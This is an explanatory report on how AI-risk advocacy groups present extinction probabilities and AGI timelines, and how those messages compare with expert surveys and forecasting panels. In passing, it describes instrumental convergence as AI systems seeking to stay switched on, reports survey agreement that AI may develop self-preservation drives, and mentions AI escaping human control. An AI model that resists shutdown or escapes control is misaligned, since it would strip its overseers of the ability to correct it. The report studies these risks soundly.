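# How advocates communicate AI risk estimates, and how far the messages match expert opinion

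## What advocates tell the public about AI risk, and where the figures come from

Several advocacy organisations warn the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. They usually support the warning with expert opinion, such as a survey result, a list of signatures, a forecast or one scientist's estimate. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is and how soon anyone could build the technology that might cause it. A leaflet or headline has room for only one figure or sentence, so whoever writes it has to choose which part of that disagreement the public hears.

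ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly in Britain and the United States, opens its website with the sentence "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". Its campaign page traces the claim to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. The signers hold that preventing extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing nuclear war and pandemics. The statement is about priorities and gives no probability or date, whereas ControlAI's version is about the size of the risk. People can treat two dangers as priorities while thinking one far more likely than the other. The Center for AI Safety had made much the same change on the day it published the statement, when the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

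A list of signers includes only people who agreed, so learning what others think requires a survey. In 2023 the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that half of the 1,321 respondents gave 5% or less, while the average was 16.2%.

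### The terms

A *timeline* is a person's or group's estimate of when a specific AI capability will arrive. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), said it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" superintelligence within a year or two, and would be surprised if superintelligence were still several decades away.

Such dates mean little until the capability is defined. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A single system that could do the jobs of an accountant, a translator and a programmer would be a candidate. Some definitions are stricter, and Microsoft AI says AGI is commonly taken to mean human-level performance at all tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, such as a system better at physics than any physics department and better at strategy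 than any military's general staff. MIRI's definition covers all "strategically relevant activities", while ControlAI uses the term for AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A system that out-thought every scientist but commanded fewer resources than a state could meet MIRI's definition and not ControlAI's.

*p(doom)* is the informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Elon Musk's is around 20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Speakers differ on both the outcome and the time limit. Some mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or *disempowerment*, which is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future and need not kill anyone. The choice of outcome can more than double the figure. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% probability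 that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and 46% that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future in some way by then. An advocate could truthfully report either number as his p(doom). Both appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

A *distribution* is the full spread of answers, or of one person's probability over different outcomes or dates. The *median* is the middle value, with half of the distribution on each side. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90%, those figures are the distribution, the median is 5%, and the mean is nearly 24%. One very high answer pulls the mean up but leaves the median where it was. The mean and median of the 2023 survey are far apart for the same reason.

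### Who sends the messages

MIRI makes the starkest claim, writing on its website that if anyone develops superintelligence soon with anything like current methods, "the most likely outcome is human extinction". It calls for an enforced global moratorium and, on its *Take Action* page, for an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and physical infrastructure needed to shut down hazardous projects. MIRI presents the extinction claim as its own judgement and writes only that many experts "share our concerns". Its "most likely" is far from the survey's 5% partly because the questions differ. MIRI assumes that somebody builds superintelligence soon with present methods, while the survey respondents were answering about future AI advances in general.

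ControlAI seeks an international ban on superintelligence, largely by briefing lawmakers, and says it has briefed more than 300. Its *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* puts the cost of a "concrete chance" of success at about $50 million a year. Besides its line about nuclear war, ControlAI tells readers that superintelligence "could arrive before 2030". People who put the chance at 5% and people who put it at 60% could both accept that wording.

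PauseAI is a volunteer movement that organises protests and lobbies politicians. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the proposal, developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI says it has spent under $600,000 in three years. A typical PauseAI line, from its *List of p(doom) values*, is "we should not allow AI companies to gamble with our future".

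The Future of Life Institute, which dates its work from 2014, also calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, in a statement with 134,015 signatures. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a broader campaign, with spending of up to $8 million, starting in five American states. On its home page, the institute warns of "increasingly powerful and uncontrollable AI systems designed to replace humans". This wording is about replacement more than extinction, and the institute attaches no probability to it.

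The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit behind the 2023 statement, combines research and training with advocacy for safety standards. Its current home page is milder than its old press release, saying that "many basic problems in AI safety have yet to be solved". The Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder Tristan Harris became known as a critic of social media, has the widest list of demands. Its seven principles in *The AI Roadmap* include independent safety testing, a legal duty of care for AI companies and internationally agreed limits. The group's *AI in Society* says that "Maintaining human control over AI is not optional" and discusses loss of control at length, but gives no extinction percentage.

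Other organizations mainly produce the estimates. AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The Forecasting Research Institute questions panels of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events; one result is *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The AI Futures Project publishes its own forecasts, including the scenario *AI 2027*.

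Some research on AI risk has ties to advocacy. The Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies in its AI Safety Index. It also supported the survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Most of the national security professionals who replied to that survey put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. AI Impacts has taken money from Effective Altruism Funds, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the effective altruism movement influenced the AI Impacts survey's questions about extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, signed the 2023 statement and has put his own p(doom) at 70%. A funder's interest in the results is a good reason to read a survey's questions closely, but it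 doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

AI companies are a separate case, because they sell the technology and also employ many of the experts whom advocates quote. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement; the press release noted that leaders from Meta had not. Observers disagree about whether commercial interest leads companies to exaggerate the risk or play it down. Some saw an Anthropic researcher's warning in September 2026 as marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. PauseAI argues in its *FAQ* that companies would prefer their customers not to worry, and that they acknowledged the danger late and under pressure from others.

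### Four forms of message

Expert estimates reach the public as survey statistics, forecast dates, joint statements and probabilities given by named people. Each form leaves out different information from the original estimates.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* begins by reporting that 48% of 738 survey respondents in 2022 saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Only survey statistics count the doubters along with the worried, but the communicator chooses which cut-off to report and which side of it. The same result could be reported as a majority putting the chance below 10%. Reassuring messages also use survey statistics. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not", based on an open question that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most.

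A forecast date, such as the one in the title of *AI 2027*, is easy to remember and, if the capability is clearly defined, easy to check later. The years before and after it in which the forecaster also thought the event quite possible are usually left out. A joint statement shows that many people accepted one wording, but not how strongly each of them believes it, and the wording has to be loose enough for all of them to sign.

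The last form cites a well-known person's estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but Axios quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage makes a guess seem as authoritative as a measurement. Her essay also shows how easily the details of an estimate change. She correctly quotes a September 2026 post in which Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% "within the next decade", but a few lines later she gives the deadline as 2030. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is largely a collection of such numbers, but it raises a different objection to them. The same high p(doom) may come from someone who thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe or from someone who thinks it can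 but won't.

### From open letters to front pages

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That spring the founders of the Center for Humane Technology presented ESPAI's 2022 result on American television. In the interview transcribed in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, Aza Raskin asked viewers to picture an aircraft that half its engineers gave a 10% chance of crashing. Hinton left Google on 1 May to speak about the danger, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May.

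Over the next two years, advocates' demands went from a pause to a prohibition. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and the MIRI book and the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement came out that autumn. *The AI Doc*, a documentary featuring the co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, opened in American cinemas in March 2026.

Extinction estimates became mainstream news in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. The warning drew over 110 million views, and Hubinger backed it. By November, general news sites were covering expert surveys on the subject. For example, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

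Most of the numbers were old. Hinton, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given similar ones before, but the audience was new. Axios observed that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside hear a safety alarm, as they would if an aircraft maker quoted those odds. Few of these new listeners knew how much other experts' estimates differed from the one they had just heard.

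### Selective and overconfident messages

A message can mislead its audience in two ways that are easily confused. *Selective communication* is reporting true figures while leaving out others that would change the audience's conclusion. *Overconfidence* is expressing more certainty than the speaker's evidence or cited experts support.

Suppose 100 researchers answer a survey about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Forty say 10% or more, 25 say between 1% and 10%, and 35 say less than 1%. A campaign then prints a leaflet that says, "Forty out of 100 AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or higher." The sentence is accurate and expresses no more certainty than the survey allows, but it is selective, because readers would think differently if they knew that 35 researchers said less than 1%. A trade association that reported only those 35 would be selective in the opposite direction.

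A second campaign publishes all 100 answers in a chart, including the 35, with the caption "AI will destroy humanity unless governments ban it." The campaign hides nothing, but its chart doesn't support the word "will", because most of the answers are below 10%. The caption "AI is safe" would be just as overconfident.

So the leaflet needs a different figure and the caption a different verb. Real messages often mix good and bad practice. In its *FAQ*, for example, PauseAI gives both the mean and the median for AI researchers, about 14% and 5%, and warns that safety specialists may lean towards alarm and other AI researchers towards optimism. It then asks readers whether they would board a plane that its engineers gave a 14% chance of crashing. Only someone who reads the whole answer has the figures needed to discount the comparison.

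## Deciding whose opinion to report

PauseAI warns that safety specialists may lean towards alarm and other AI researchers towards optimism. This warning applies to any sentence that begins "experts say". Several groups can fairly be called experts, and their typical estimates of the chance of a catastrophe this century range from well under 1% to 25%.

The highest figures come from people whose job is to prevent catastrophes. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small meeting for leaders in that field, the Summit on Existential Security. Its organisers surveyed the attendees in February 2026, and 59 let them publish their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has included both specialists and superforecasters in several projects. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, and since 2025 it has surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy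 researchers and economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which had 339 experts.

Two other surveys covered more of the field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, gathered 475 responses for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned 1,013 experts in the United States.

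Severin Field, an AI safety researcher, surveyed 111 people who study or build AI to learn why experts disagree (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Field, Douglas and Krueger then interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

| Who answered | When | How many | Question | Result |
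|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security attendees | February 2026 | 59 | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25%, range 5% to 95% |
| The same attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Year with a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI able to automate over 90% of 2025 job roles | Median 2033 |
| Persuasion Tournament: superforecasters and AI specialists | June to October 2022 | 169, including specialists in other risks | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians: superforecasters 0.38%, AI specialists 3% |
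| The same participants | June to October 2022 | 169 | Chance by 2100 that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Medians: superforecasters 2.1%, AI specialists 12% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts | May to June 2026 | Panel of 339 in 2025 | Chance by 2100 that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |
| The same panel | April to May 2026 | Panel of 339 in 2025 | Chance that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when | Medians: 80%; if so, 2050 |
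| Respondents to the AAAI survey | Report of March 2025 | 475 | Whether scaling up current AI approaches will yield AGI | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AI experts in the Pew survey | August to October 2024 | 1,013 | AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% very or somewhat positive |
| Academics, engineers and safety researchers | Paper of 2025 | 111 | Agreement that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agree |
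| Researchers at companies, universities and nonprofits | August to September 2025 | 25 | Open interviews about automating AI research | 20 put it among the most severe and urgent AI risks |

The questions differ, so these rows don't rank the groups from most to least worried. The summit question doesn't name AI as the cause, and it combines extinction with disempowerment. One attendee put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. The AAAI question is about a research method, and someone can doubt that larger versions of today's systems will become AGI but still expect AGI soon by another route.

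The Pew result is just as easy to misuse, since an expert can expect AI to do America good on balance and still fear a 5% chance of disaster. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel much the same question, and 57.5% of the experts expected a positive effect (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A few weeks later the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance of mass death from AI if progress is rapid. A communicator who quotes only one of these results conveys either the panel's optimism or its alarm, but not both.

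The table has no row for the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, in which a majority favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The summary at the head of the article doesn't say how many people responded, who they were or what options they had. That majority may combine a large group who want a modest delay with a small group who want a ban. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research until researchers can fully control such systems. Both results could be right, because a person can favour slowing and oppose halting, and opinion may have changed between the surveys. Without the questionnaire, an advocate can fairly write "more than half of the researchers in one survey" but not "most AI researchers".

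### Why each group leans one way

A *selection effect* is a distortion caused by respondents differing from the group they supposedly represent. The summit survey has a large selection effect. Its least worried respondent gave 5%, which was the median answer among AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. The two surveys' questions were not identical, but nobody in the published sample seems to have been less worried than a typical researcher.

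Someone who read the arguments ten years ago and put the danger at one in a thousand probably went to work on something else. Expected timelines also affect who enters the field, since a person who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to make a career of AI safety now. Some of the agreement among safety specialists therefore predates their work in the field.

Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who doubt the danger may never have studied it. Field asked the 111 respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. And 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard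 of the term, which is inconsistent with the 37% who reported knowing at least a little about it.) The least worried respondents knew the terms least well, and Field concludes that communicators should start by explaining the basic concepts.

That advice assumes that unfamiliarity causes the doubt, but worry could just as easily lead people to read about safety. People can also know an idea without knowing the jargon for it. For example, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. The most worried respondents had a gap in knowledge too, as they knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

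The comparison between professions is based on very few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and most of them came through one Cambridge fellowship. Every average Field reports for them is a multiple of 1/7, which suggests that seven people answered. Still, their averages are far from everyone else's. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

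Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. An advocacy organisation could accurately quote the 77%, and an AI company the 43%.

Survey results also depend on who replies. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined, telling Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. The Persuasion Tournament's organisers struggled to find specialists willing to spend months on the project, and those who agreed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

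Selection doesn't explain everything, though. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Company researchers and academics

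The 25 interviewees' views differed by employer. Seven worked at a frontier AI company (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits. They discussed whether a feedback loop could arise in which an AI system good at AI research designs a better successor, which designs a better one, and so on. Most described a gradual path towards this loop, from coding assistants to systems that run whole research projects. The academics were more sceptical that explosive growth would follow.

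This divide has two plausible explanations, and we can't tell from 25 interviews how much each contributes. One is that company researchers may see evidence that academics don't. OpenAI, for example, spent six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4. This information gap could widen, because 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems best at coding and research for their own use. The other explanation is that people who believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join companies that are betting on it.

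Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom 20 put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They found seven participants through literature searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through contacts and recommendations. Although the interviewers asked for recommendations of people who might disagree, the participants were researchers who had already thought about the subject, so it would be a mistake to report the result as the view of "80% of AI researchers".

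Field (2026) makes a smaller slip of this kind in a popular account, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, which says that "researchers at top AI companies" worry about automating their own job more than any other. Fewer than half of the 25 had ever worked at a frontier company. There is other evidence of the worry at such companies, though only from people who chose to sign a statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees, warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human control.

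### Specialists and superforecasters

The Persuasion Tournament came close to testing whether sceptics doubt AI risk only because they haven't heard the arguments. According to the account Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. Few people changed their minds. At the end, the median AI specialist's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the median superforecaster's.

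The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried specialists put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. So exposure to the arguments is not enough to produce concern, even though Field's correlation might suggest otherwise. The specialists' figures are also open to doubt, because the organisers gave Tournament participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and people who are unsure tend to stay near a number they have just seen.

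By mid-2025, 38 of the Tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Both groups had underestimated that progress. Specialists had given the outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which specialists had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

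The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons. A link between accuracy and belief about extinction would help a communicator most, but the institute found none. The participants with the best short-term records were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

Superforecasters are no longer the group that expects little from AI, as they were in 2022. In the spring 2026 wave of the expert panel, their median year for AGI was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In the following wave, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%.

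The institute's summary reports the panel's AGI date as "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but that year is conditional. Panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. They then gave a year on the assumption that this happens, which produced the median of 2050. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and would reach even odds only some years later. The definition was also demanding, because the system had to outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

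An earlier wave contained a similar shift. The institute asked experts what percentage of panellists would judge, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". It then told the public that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected that share of colleagues to call it rapid anyway.

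The message can also depend on which wave of the panel's survey is cited. The latest wave, from June and July 2026, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. The panel has also given a 10% chance of mass death in the same rapid-progress scenario.

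### Which group to trust, and about what

The people who build AI have the best view of what it can do, and their recent forecasting record is good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who read the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have forecast progress well. This makes it harder to dismiss the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence by pointing out, as Murphy and colleagues do, that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of them.

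However, someone who is right about how fast AI improves may still be wrong about whether it will kill people. AI builders also have money and careers at stake, which is one reason Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Safety specialists have spent the most time studying AI catastrophe, including how a system might escape control. On most subjects, that would be reason enough to report their opinion over others'. But few people enter AI safety without already believing that the danger is serious, and no extinction has occurred against which to check their estimates. In cardiology, by contrast, people can enter the field without thinking heart disease is especially dangerous, and deaths from it eventually show which cardiologists were wrong.

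Superforecasters earned the name by forecasting accurately on questions that were later resolved, and few of them depend on AI for a living. But their skill may not transfer to AI, because they built their records on short-term questions, many of them about geopolitics, where the past is a good guide. They did worse than the specialists at forecasting AI progress, which was harder to predict from the past. In the Tournament, individual superforecasters and specialists also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

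Reporting the opinion of the whole field protects a communicator from the charge of picking a convenient group, and a sample of a thousand is harder to dismiss than one of 59. But many respondents are then answering questions outside their own work. A researcher who makes image recognition faster has no special knowledge of whether governments could contain a hostile AI system, and may have thought little about it before the survey arrived.

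On timelines, the evidence favours giving more weight to company and specialist forecasts than a communicator would have given them in 2022, while allowing for company leaders' tendency to predict dates that are too early. On extinction, the evidence does not justify reporting any one group's opinion alone. A sensible minimum is to report two groups whose selection effects push their estimates in opposite directions, such as safety specialists and superforecasters, and to include the question each group was asked.

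### Who counts as an "AI safety leader"?

The summit survey led to an argument about this when its organisers published it on an online forum. They described the attendees as "leaders and key thinkers in the x-risk [existential risk] and AI safety communities". They also warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already took the risks seriously.

One critic thought the warning was too weak. The critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by some of the best-known proponents of those ideas, polled them, and presented the result as what the field's leaders think. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group but doubted that the memos had much influence on the answers, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos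 were prominent and many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos.

The objection about memos applies more to some results than to others. A memo is unlikely to have changed many long-held estimates of extinction risk. But several popular memos urged more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents then said this deserved more resources.

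Another critic named five camps that the survey might have missed or under-represented: MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact. An attendee replied that about half of the five had been decently represented. Including more people from MIRI would probably raise the 25% median, while including more academics would probably lower it. The critic also thought the sample was too broad, because only a few people really lead each camp.

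A third objection was to the label "AI safety leader." People who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The label therefore excludes many people who work on making AI safe but don't expect it to end humanity. It also makes the agreement on dates look stronger than it is. The middle half of the attendees' AGI estimates fell between 2031 and 2036, a narrow range for a question on which AI researchers in general differ by many decades.

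None of the critics disputed the arithmetic. But shortening the result to "AI safety leaders see a 25% risk of extinction from AI" enlarges the group, leaves out permanent loss of control, and attributes the whole risk to AI when the estimate covered any cause. An accurate version would be "Fifty-nine people at a meeting on existential risk gave a median 25% chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100."

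## Reading an expert survey before quoting it

One careful sentence can cover most of what matters about the summit survey, which had 59 respondents. ESPAI is harder to quote because its 2,778 respondents in 2023 saw different sets of questions, and small changes of wording produced very different answers. According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 shared the theme that researchers think "there's a 5 percent chance artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity". That summary leaves out how many people answered the question behind the 5%, and that the question also covered outcomes in which humanity survives.

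### Who received the questions

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe their method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025. For the 2023 survey, they tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 people. After 1,607 messages bounced, 18,459 working addresses remained, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Dividing the 2,650 people who finished the survey by all 20,066 addresses gives 13% instead.

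The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team first offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 to take the survey, which took about 15 minutes.

The organisers didn't pick anyone for their opinions, which is a clear advantage over a summit's guest list, but their choice of venues still matters. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that the survey's list of venues omitted the main conferences on AI ethics. The team had expanded from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023 and found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. But the new venues were also general AI conferences and a machine-learning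 journal, so this is weak evidence of how ethicists would have answered.

To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. Each respondent saw four of 39 tasks that AI might learn to do, so each task received only about 250 estimates. The two questions about human-level AI produced 1,714 and 774 usable forecasts. Random selection makes these smaller groups fair samples of everyone who replied, but "2,778 researchers say" is wrong for almost every figure in the paper. Only 655 people answered the question about extinction within 100 years because the rest received a different version, which critics could mistake for three-quarters of respondents refusing to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

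### How many forecasts become one year

For each question about dates, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the *fixed-probabilities* format). The other half estimated the chance within set periods, for example 10, 20 and 50 years (the *fixed-years* format). The team then fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every other year.

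Finally, the team averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the event has happened by year t, the combined forecast for n people is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the headline is 2047. It would also be 2047 if all three had said 50%.

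The real respondents were closer to the first case. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, combined the two questions about human-level AI. For 2048, a quarter of the forecasts were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%. The much narrower band around the combined curve in the original charts is a confidence interval for the average. It shrank between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, even though their opinions had not converged.

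Adamczewski also checked how much the processing affects the result. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Such errors hardly changed the combined forecast. Using the median instead of the average changed it more, lowering the probabilities for early years and raising them for late ones. Adamczewski uses the median but has "very low" confidence that it is better.

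The format of the question had a large effect. The combined forecast reached even odds of human-level AI after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years in the fixed-years format. The raw answers also differed. The median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years, but the median answer for the chance within 20 years was only 30%. The team assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have had much the same opinions. The published date gives both formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

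### 2047 or 2116

The gap between the two questions about human-level AI is even larger. One was about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about *full automation of labour*, which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were told to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

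| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and the earlier surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years. Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so full automation should be feasible about as soon as HLMI. If machines can do every task a surgeon does, for example, they can presumably do a surgeon's job.

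The HLMI and full-automation questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the full-automation question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date, whether from more careful thought or from too much attention to one difficult job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may slip into forecasting adoption despite the instructions. They don't know which explanation is right.

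The average forecast reaches a 50% chance of full automation in 2116, but few individual forecasts are close to that average. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities of full automation by 2100, he found one large group near zero and another near certainty, with few in between.

Writers who quote the survey usually give the HLMI date and leave out the later date for full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the preprint and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts has also favored the HLMI date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) led with the HLMI forecast and admitted in the same sentence that it was "biasedly not including data" on full automation. Sarma and colleagues list the HLMI date, 2047, among the key findings on timelines but discuss full automation under the limitations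 of surveys. They also call 2047 a "median estimate", although it comes from averaged curves.

An advocate can make researchers seem to expect human-level AI within a working lifetime by quoting only 2047, and a company lobbyist can make it seem generations away by quoting only 2116. Adamczewski would combine the questions and report a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This prevents anyone from picking the convenient date, but it also hides how much the answer depends on the wording. If there is room, it is better to give both dates: "In 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116."

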